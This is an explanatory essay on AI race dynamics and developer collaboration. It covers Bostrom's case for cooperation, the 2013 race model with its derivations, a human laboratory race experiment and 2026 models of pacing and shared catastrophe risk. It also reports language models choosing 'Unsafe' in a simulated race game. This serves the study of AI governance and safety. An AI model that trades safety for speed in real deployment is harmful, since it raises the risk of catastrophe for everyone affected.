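# Whether collaboration among AI developers would slow development, fund more safety work and spread the benefits

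## The argument for collaboration and its conditions

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Collaboration among AI developers means any arrangement in which these rivals act together, from exchanging safety findings to merging several projects into one. Its advocates expect it to slow development, increase safety work (the research, testing and safeguards that keep AI systems from causing serious harm), spread knowledge of how to control advanced AI, and divide the gains more fairly. Critics answer that developers who act together may gain power that nobody can check.

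The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for collaboration in "The strategic picture", a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence is his word for a system that far exceeds human intelligence in virtually every field. Whoever builds one faces the control problem of ensuring that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend. Bostrom feared that competition would leave too little time and money to solve it.

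### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom starts from what he calls a race dynamic, which arises when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if no such rival exists. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they believed, wrongly, that Germany might be close to one. How far competitors put speed before safety depends on how close the race is, how many teams take part, how much ability and luck matter, whether the teams have similar goals, and what each team believes about these factors.

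A race reduces safety because the people and computing power a team puts into precautions cannot go into building the system. A team that fears losing therefore trims its precautions, and its rivals notice and trim theirs. Bostrom concluded from a formal model of the race that in the extreme case, where all teams are equally able, the least careful team wins and each has reason to spend nothing on safety. *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online group that read Bostrom's book together in 2015, points out that the winner has to live with the system it has built. A team that spends nothing on safety would therefore often do better to spend something, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a system worth having. On that reasoning, a race produces less safety than the teams themselves would like, but not necessarily none.

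Collaboration removes the fear of being overtaken, and two of Bostrom's benefits follow from that alone. A project without a close rival can develop more slowly, and it can spend more on precautions without losing its lead. These benefits are separate, because a developer may slow down without doing anything useful with the extra time, or hire more safety researchers without slowing down.

Collaboration could also reduce conflict, mainly when it is between states. If the winner takes everything, a state that is falling behind may attack its rival's project in desperation, and the leader, foreseeing this, may attack first. Bostrom thinks that companies and university teams would do each other far less direct damage, and that most of the expected harm from competition comes from reduced precaution rather than from conflict.

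Sharing ideas about how to control AI depends on goodwill, because projects that distrust each other keep their methods to themselves. But Bostrom says in an endnote that developers who talk freely about control will also find it easier to share ideas about making AI more capable, which offsets part of the benefit.

He is even more cautious about claiming that collaboration leads to equal outcomes, since a small project run by an altruist might share everything. But sponsors want at least their own fair share, so a project with many sponsors satisfies more people from the outset. Outsiders are also more likely to know someone inside it. Public oversight is more likely too, though if a single government provides it, one nation might keep the gains. Members of a larger project also give up less by sharing with everyone else. If nine tenths of humanity already belong, including the rest means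 giving up at most a tenth of what the members hold. A promise to share also eases the race, because people who stand to benefit equally from any project's success have little reason to fight over who finishes first.

Bostrom thought developers could agree most easily while nobody knew who would win, since a clear front-runner gains little from agreeing to share the prize. But he thought few people would see the need for a formal agreement until superintelligence looked near. For the time being, he recommended only a moral norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

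Bostrom's later *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) complicates the first benefit. He considers how delay would affect people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day and who might live far longer if superintelligence transformed medicine. Considering only them, he favours quick progress until a capable system exists, then perhaps a pause of months or a few years before full deployment so that researchers can test the system itself. He deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them would give more weight to the risk of extinction. The leading developer could pause alone for as long as its lead lasted, but Bostrom puts present leads at a few months, so a longer pause would require rivals to agree or a government to step in.

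### What each form of collaboration can deliver

Bostrom's list treats collaboration as one thing. In practice the forms differ a good deal in what they can do.

Sharing findings is the lightest form of collaboration. Laboratories can test each other's models, report accidents and near misses, exchange methods for making models behave as intended, or pool computing power for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends all of these. These measures spread knowledge of how to control AI, and they make safety budgets go further because laboratories don't have to repeat each other's work. But none of them obliges developers to slow down, even if they share every safety result they have.

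Collaboration may even speed up the race if developers share the wrong things. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), approves of openness about safety techniques almost without reservation. He is more wary of openness about algorithms and source code, because it evens out developers' abilities and brings more of them close to the lead. If the work needed to control a finished system takes six months, a developer with a one-year lead can do it and stay ahead, but a developer with a one-week lead has to choose between doing the work and keeping the lead. With enough close competitors, at least one will skip the work.

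Developers can also trade knowledge for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (International Atomic Energy Agency), Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. But when the rewards of leadership are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are.

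Common standards go further than shared findings because they govern what developers do. If every developer has to pass the same tests before a release, none gains by skipping them, and the least careful developers have to spend more on safety. Standards slow development only by the time compliance takes, which developers may keep short if they write the standards themselves.

To reduce haste directly, developers need to limit their speed. They might agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, another of Felstead's examples, or to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, which is called pacing. Such a limit gives developers more time, but safety work increases only if they use that time for it. The limit also raises a problem under US antitrust law, which protects competition, because antitrust authorities look for agreements among rivals to restrict output.

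A merger into a joint project could in principle deliver everything on Bostrom's list. The former rivals would stop racing one another, their safety researchers would work from the same results, and each sponsor would have a claim on the gains. Much would depend on who stays outside, because the project is still in a race if its members fear an outside competitor. Bostrom cites the physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station as precedents for cooperation on this scale, but he expects a joint superintelligence project to need extremely tight security in place of scientific openness. Cross-investment is a milder version, in which companies own stock in each other and so lose less when a rival wins.

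### Brundage's reservations

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, agreed with much of the chapter but set out his doubts for the reading group. He wrote that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. If progress comes slowly and in small steps, a highly secretive international project makes less sense.

Brundage also doubted that safety and capability conflict as neatly as they do in the race model. Many researchers care about safety. Customers may prefer careful companies, and a system that works closely with people over long periods may have to be safe to be useful. A company in that position would invest in safety out of self-interest, whatever its rivals did. He complained, too, that "AI" is too broad a category for this kind of analysis, because the urgency of collaboration depends on what the developers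 are building.

One participant in *Superintelligence 28* was not persuaded, arguing that little needs to be done where incentives already favour safety, so attention should go to the cases where they don't. This is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't answer Brundage's factual question. Bostrom's case is only as strong as the conflict between safety and speed, which may range from sharp to absent depending on the safeguard.

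In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) raised the more practical objection that Bostrom recommends cross-investment without explaining how anyone could get competing companies to do it.

### When rivals cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe a race to cut safety as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so companies that cooperate can still compete over research and customers.

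In most established industries, buyers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products, which discourages companies from cutting safety to compete. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and its maker may not be able to either. Much of the harm can fall on people who neither built nor bought the system. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Some failures to cooperate, such as price wars, hurt sellers but help the public, while a race to cut safety can hurt both.

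The argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, because otherwise companies have little reason to cut corners for it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research on other markets in which latecomers often did better by learning from the pioneer.

They set out the choice as a small calculation. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's eyes, that its rival will cooperate. The developer receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is then rational when

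*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

If, for illustration, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so cooperation is the worse choice at any value of *p*. If a regulator fines the lone defector so that *c* falls to 2, the right side becomes *p* + 1, and cooperation is the better choice once *p* is above one half. If the cooperating developer also suffers less when its rival defects, so that *b* rises to 0.5, the threshold drops to one third.

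Each term in the formula corresponds to a condition that makes cooperation likelier:

- High trust (a high *p*). A developer opens its laboratory to visitors, and its rival can see that the safety tests really take place.
- Shared upside (a high *a*). Hospitals start to buy diagnostic systems from both companies once both have good safety records.
- Low exposure (a *b* that does little damage). A company that delays a launch for more tests loses a few weeks of sales to a careless rival, and keeps its place in the market.
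- Low advantage (a low *c*). A company that skips the tests pays a fine larger than its profit from launching early.
- Shared downside (a low *d*). Both companies expect that if both cut corners, an accident will drive customers away from the whole industry.

These conditions affect one another. A company that visibly trusts its rival more tends to be trusted more in return, and visible distrust tends to produce more distrust. Cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close, because cheating then brings a larger gain. A developer that expects to deal with its rival again has a reason to keep its word, but very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round. Askell and colleagues derive all this from the formula and do not measure it in AI companies. They concede that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has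 kept an agreement.

Trust may be the most important condition for collaboration between states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a race would then expose the competing states to war, loss of control over the system and damage to liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same, much as in the example with the fine. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes uniform global standards with binding enforcement as unrealistic under present mistrust, but supports partial coordination because it makes participants less uncertain about how the others will respond.

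The opposing worry is that collaboration may remove the check that rivals place on one another, leaving a few people or one body in control of advanced AI with no one able to restrain them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a joint project of the United States and its allies would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

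### Five questions for any arrangement

Developers and governments have since tried or proposed arrangements of all these kinds. Leaving aside war between states, Bostrom's claims raise four questions about each arrangement, and the worry about power raises a fifth.

1. Did it, or would it, reduce haste? The evidence would be a model that a developer trained or released later than it otherwise would have.
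2. Did it, or would it, raise safety work? Money, staff and tests count here if the developers would not have supplied them alone.
3. Did it, or would it, spread knowledge of control? A rival has to learn a method that it lacked, and preferably use it.
4. Did it, or would it, spread the benefits? People other than the developers and their investors have to receive something they can rely on.
5. Could it concentrate power instead? The answer depends on who could still compete with the parties, or overrule them.

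## The 2013 race model and a laboratory race

Bostrom's claim that a race erodes safety comes from a game theory model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much precaution self-interested teams would take if each wanted to build the first powerful AI. Different forms of collaboration change different quantities in the model. It contains no data on how people behave, but in 2026 two researchers collected some by having pairs of people play a simplified AI race and paying them according to the result.

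### How the race works

The model has *n* teams. Each team's capability *c*, its skill at building AI, is drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

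A team that wins without a disaster receives 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, a losing team receives 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The limit *µ* determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 10, a team that skips all its precautions adds only 1 to its score, while differences in ability can be ten times as large. If *µ* is 0.1, a careless team beats almost any careful one, however able.

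Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, the solution is a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same level of safety and no team can gain by changing its level alone.

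To find it, suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

1. The cut raises its score by *ε*, and its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. This is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than *ε*, and it is the same for any number of teams.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The difference is *e* × *s*, so the expected gain from the cut is *ε* × *e* × *s*/*µ*.
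3. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
4. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which means that *e* × *s*/*µ* = 1/*n*.

Rearranging gives

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

and a disaster risk of 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If *µ* is at least as large as *e* × *n*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. Otherwise, teams that start from full safety each gain by trimming it a little, then a little more, until they reach the level in the formula. Bostrom's extreme case, in which equally able teams spend nothing on safety, appears as *µ* shrinks to zero.

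### Merging teams and sharing the gains

Let *µ* = 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in ability. Five teams with *e* = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 0.8. If mergers reduce the five teams to two, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 0.5. If the five stay separate but agree to share enough of the gains to lower *e* to 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the risk is 0.6. Two teams with *e* = 0.5 take full precautions, and the risk is 0.

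A merger lowers *n*, so each remaining team is more likely to win and has to worry more about the safety of its own AI. Sharing lowers *e*, so a team has less to lose if a rival wins. Because the formula multiplies *e* by *n*, a modest amount of both merging and sharing can achieve as much as a large amount of either alone.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds profit-sharing to the model. Suppose that enmity, *e*, is 1 and the winner gives half its gains to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits. The outcome is then worth half as much to a losing team as to the winner, instead of nothing, so teams make the same choices as they would if *e* were 0.5. The number of competitors stays the same. If the teams care less about the causes, enmity falls by less.

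A merger may also reduce enmity between the groups that join. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to lower *e*, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. However, they treat a merged team like any other, with a capability between 0 and *µ*. In practice, a merger of strong teams might create a large lead, which would leave more room for precaution, or the new organisation might work badly.

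These results cannot settle whether having fewer teams would be better for people outside them, because the model leaves those people out. It therefore gives no evidence about how widely the benefits would spread. It also doesn't count concentration of power as a harm. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, so a losing team never does worse under a successful rival than in a disaster. A reader who fears one unchecked winner more than an accident would reject that assumption, and therefore much of the argument for merging.

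### When rivals know each other's strength

The model's least expected result concerns openness, which collaboration often involves. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

A team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses

*s* = *c* / (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble. Provided that *µ* is below *e* × *n* − *e* + 1, the overall risk of disaster is

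1 − (*n* × *µ*) / ((*n* + 1) × (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1))

When everyone's capability is public, the ablest team always wins, but its lead over the second team, *Δ*, limits how safe it can be. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by being less safe by more than *Δ*, so its prize would be worth less than *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × (*n* + 1)) when *µ* is at most *e*. When *µ* is greater than *e*, the formula has an extra term because some leaders are far enough ahead to choose full safety.

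The risk of disaster for *µ* = 1 comes out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

With *e* = 1, public knowledge raises the risk from 0.80 to 0.83 for five teams and from 0.50 to 0.67 for two. The risk rises because the top two teams tend to be close. With five teams, the gap between them and the winner's safety both average one sixth, whereas ignorant teams would choose a safety level of one fifth. With two teams, both average one third, whereas ignorant teams would choose one half. Collaboration that tells developers exactly how close their rivals are can therefore make a race more dangerous.

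Real developers can hardly avoid learning something about their own strength, so their practical choice is usually between the last two columns. At *µ* = 1, sharing that knowledge with rivals does not change the risk when enmity is at its maximum, but lowers it when enmity is 0.5.

The advice reverses when capability matters more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 5, the risk is about 5% if each team knows only its own capability and about 19% if everything is public. When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever a rival is close behind, even if both are very capable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can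 damage the trust that rivals need for an agreement.

These results also depend on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think this assumption is too strong because research involves luck. In their model of a race between two states, a higher score only improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge is then less dangerous than private knowledge, unless a small lead is nearly decisive. A state that learns it is far behind may compete less hard, and this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering a close rival. Openness also helps in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a joint slowdown.

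These results don't count against sharing methods for controlling AI. Bova and colleagues interpret *µ* as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it safe. On that reading, a shared method that makes safety easier to achieve raises *µ*, which lowers the risk whatever the teams know about capabilities. For five teams with *e* = 1 that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, raising *µ* from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 0.8 to 0.6. Sharing algorithms could raise the risk if it brings weak teams level with strong ones, because smaller differences in ability mean a lower *µ*. This fits Bostrom's later advice to be open about safety techniques but wary of openness about algorithms.

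### When more teams are safer

Adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

This is a poor argument for keeping developers apart. At *e* = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only once *µ* passes about 3.8, by which point the risk has fallen to about 5%. In the more dangerous races, where *µ* is low, extra teams increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that splitting up an existing team would help only if its former members could forget one another's capabilities.

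### Safety as a cost to speed

A more serious objection is that the score, *c* − *s*, makes every unit of precaution take away a unit of speed, so no safety measure can help a team to win. This subtraction is open to Brundage's doubt that safety and capability conflict so neatly.

If a unit of precaution reduced speed by only half a unit, cutting safety would improve a team's chance of winning by half as much, and the equilibrium level of safety would double, up to the maximum of 1. Five teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 would choose 0.4 instead of 0.2. If precaution did not reduce speed at all, they would choose full safety however many rivals they had. The figure of 0.8 therefore depends on the assumption that each unit of precaution reduces speed by a full unit. Armstrong and colleagues do not measure how much precaution reduces speed in practice, which probably differs from one safeguard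 to another.

The subtraction also merges two benefits that Bostrom listed separately, slower development and more safety work, because a team in the model slows down only by taking more precautions.

Finally, each team chooses only once before the race ends. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that this leaves out questions about what rivals can observe and how they might coordinate over time. No team can see a rival take care and then do the same, or keep a promise for as long as the rival does. Much of the case for collaboration rests on such responses, and studying them requires a race with several rounds.

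### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran such a race with human players. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

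Each player acted as a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

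The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

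In a single round, Unsafe always earned more points than Safe. Over the whole race, however, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. So in the two riskier groups, both players would have done better if both had always chosen Safe. Yet a player whose rival always chose Safe could take the whole prize with a single Unsafe round, because a half-step lead was enough to win. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that one choice carried a 10% risk of a setback even under the 90% cap.

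People chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction that people would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict how often people chose Unsafe, but it did not.

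The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results did not match their predictions. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is weak evidence that risk matters, because the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up more than two thirds of the 10% group and less than a quarter of the 60% group.

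### Copying a rival and falling behind

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices. The clearest was that players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

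Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind increased the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 57%. This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

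Even the response to rivals is less certain than it first looks. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows each pair to have its own overall rate of Unsafe play. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may come from pairs in which both people were bold from the start.

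These findings about rivals and race position were all exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The researchers describe the findings as associations, not as proof that one choice caused the next. No participants developed the technology alone, so the experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe rounds.

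For collaboration, the most useful result is still that players tended to copy each other. If developers behave similarly, visible restraint by one could encourage restraint in another, and a visible lapse could spread. The experiment does not test the danger in the 2013 model, which came from knowing a rival's capability rather than its conduct. All players had the same two speeds to choose from, so there were no differences in capability to discover. They also could not talk, make promises or agree on a common pace. Fernández Domingos and Han name commitments and coordinated slowdowns as things to test next.

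The accompanying simulation gives a reason to prefer conditional restraint. Four strategies compete in it: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is never stable, because a rival can win with one Unsafe round. Under the 90% cap, the only stable strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

But part of that success comes from the rules of the game. The copying player stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival for the rest of the race, loses, and so escapes the setback. In the 2013 model, the disaster strikes every team, including those that lose the race.

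### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) how language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model tended to behave within a narrow range, while individual people varied far more. Telling a model that it ran a risk-loving company instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

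It is doubtful that such choices reflect any understanding of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not give this test to the models in the main comparison.

They also ran races with three, four and five players, which might have tested the claim that more teams mean more danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, so these exploratory figures neither support nor undermine the 2013 result.

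## Two 2026 models of rivals under a shared risk of catastrophe

In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called on developers to slow down together, Fudenberg and Koh published a model of two firms that, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, watch each other and can change speed at any time. Two months later Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much faster rival laboratories might develop AI than under a common rule that limits them all. In both models a catastrophe would wipe out every developer's profits, so even a selfish company has a reason to be careful.

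### When two firms would hold back

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents the most capable system that safety research and public institutions can handle at the time.

A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) depends on how far the leader is above the threshold. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because the dangerous system still exists and the firms have to wait for safety to catch up.

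Each unit of capability a firm adds raises its own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose that both firms start on the threshold and that the hazard is the same, *λ*, at any distance above it.

- If both pace at speed *g*, they stay on the threshold. Their profits grow at the rate *g* × (*α* − *β*) without risk, and are worth 1/(*r* − *g* × (*α* − *β*)) times current profits.
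- If both race, their profits grow at the full rate *α* − *β*. But a disaster may end them, which has the same effect on their value as a higher discount rate. They are worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) times current profits.

Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

The right side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. If *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.1, the hazard must be at least 0.05 for pacing to be worth as much as racing, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year if time is in years. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profits. Racing is worth about 14 times current profits at a hazard of 0.02, and less than 8 times at a hazard of 0.08.

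This calculation compares what the firms earn if both pace with what they earn if both race. It leaves open whether one of them would break away. To settle that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could gain by changing its own behaviour, whatever position the two are in. They find three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two level firms pacing for good.
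- From there up to (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

If *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the middle region runs from 5% to 15% a year. The lower boundary is the same as in the joint comparison because a firm that breaks away and races earns at least what it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. The upper boundary is higher because a leader that slows down alone accepts slower profit growth without its rival slowing down in return. When the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same.

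Collaboration would help most in the middle region, where both firms would earn more by pacing but neither can bring that about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader waits at the threshold for its rival to catch up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. It has no reason to wait unless it expects its rival to slow down too, and an agreement could create that expectation. If one firm breaks the agreement, both go back to racing, and no other punishment is needed.

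Below the lower boundary, an agreement would not help, because both firms prefer to race. Most people would probably want them to slow down at a 4% annual risk of disaster, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down. Voluntary collaboration among profit-seeking companies may therefore fail to address a range of serious risks.

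Pacing also has a drawback for the leader, which must let its rival catch up. If the leader is already far above the threshold, the wait is so long that it prefers to keep racing and stay ahead. An agreement that developers put off may therefore no longer be in the leader's interest. This is a problem if, as Bostrom expected, few people see the need for an agreement until superintelligence looks near.

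### Hidden capabilities

Developers often have more capable models than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and releasing it, and assume that a rival learns about the model only on release. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead before its rival responds. The rival cannot close the gap once both are racing at full speed, so the first firm keeps its lead until a disaster strikes.

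A longer lag gives a larger lead, and if the lag is too long, the firms can no longer sustain pacing. With the illustrative values above, pacing survives a lag of up to about three years if the hazard is 8% a year, about one year if it is 6%, and none if it is 5%. These lengths depend on made-up profit figures and should not be taken literally, but the pattern is that secrecy does most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag, but hidden development also makes mutual racing possible again.

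Firms could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator who works inside the company, and give the example of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that tests advanced AI models.

The time available to respond may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. The later a country secretly breaks the pause, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier, so inspectors have to work faster as the pause continues. Cooperation remains possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

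### How much faster rivals go

Gan's paper models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. It chooses the share for capability research once, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the time spent with each risky system.

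Two forces make the laboratories go faster than they would if they set their pace together. The first is a contest for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value at the end of the period. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. But if every laboratory arrived a year earlier, nobody's odds would change, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the effort to get ahead.

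The other force is the hazard externality, the risk of catastrophe that one developer's speed imposes on others. A laboratory that speeds up endangers the value of all three laboratories but considers only the danger to its own value.

Gan measures these forces by asking how much safety a month of delay must buy before a laboratory accepts it. Safety here means a fall in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Under a common rule, all three laboratories wait together, and the only cost is a month's discounting of 0.25%. A laboratory that waits alone slows only one of the three projects, so it gets a third of the reduction in hazard for the same cost. It therefore requires the month to be worth three times as much, or 0.75%. It also falls behind in the contest, which adds another 7.5%. With *N* laboratories, a discount rate *r*, a contest sensitivity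 *κ* and a prize share *π*, the requirement is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

A racing laboratory thus rejects any delay worth less than 8.25% a month, while a common rule would accept anything above 0.25%. The results differ accordingly:

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
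| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

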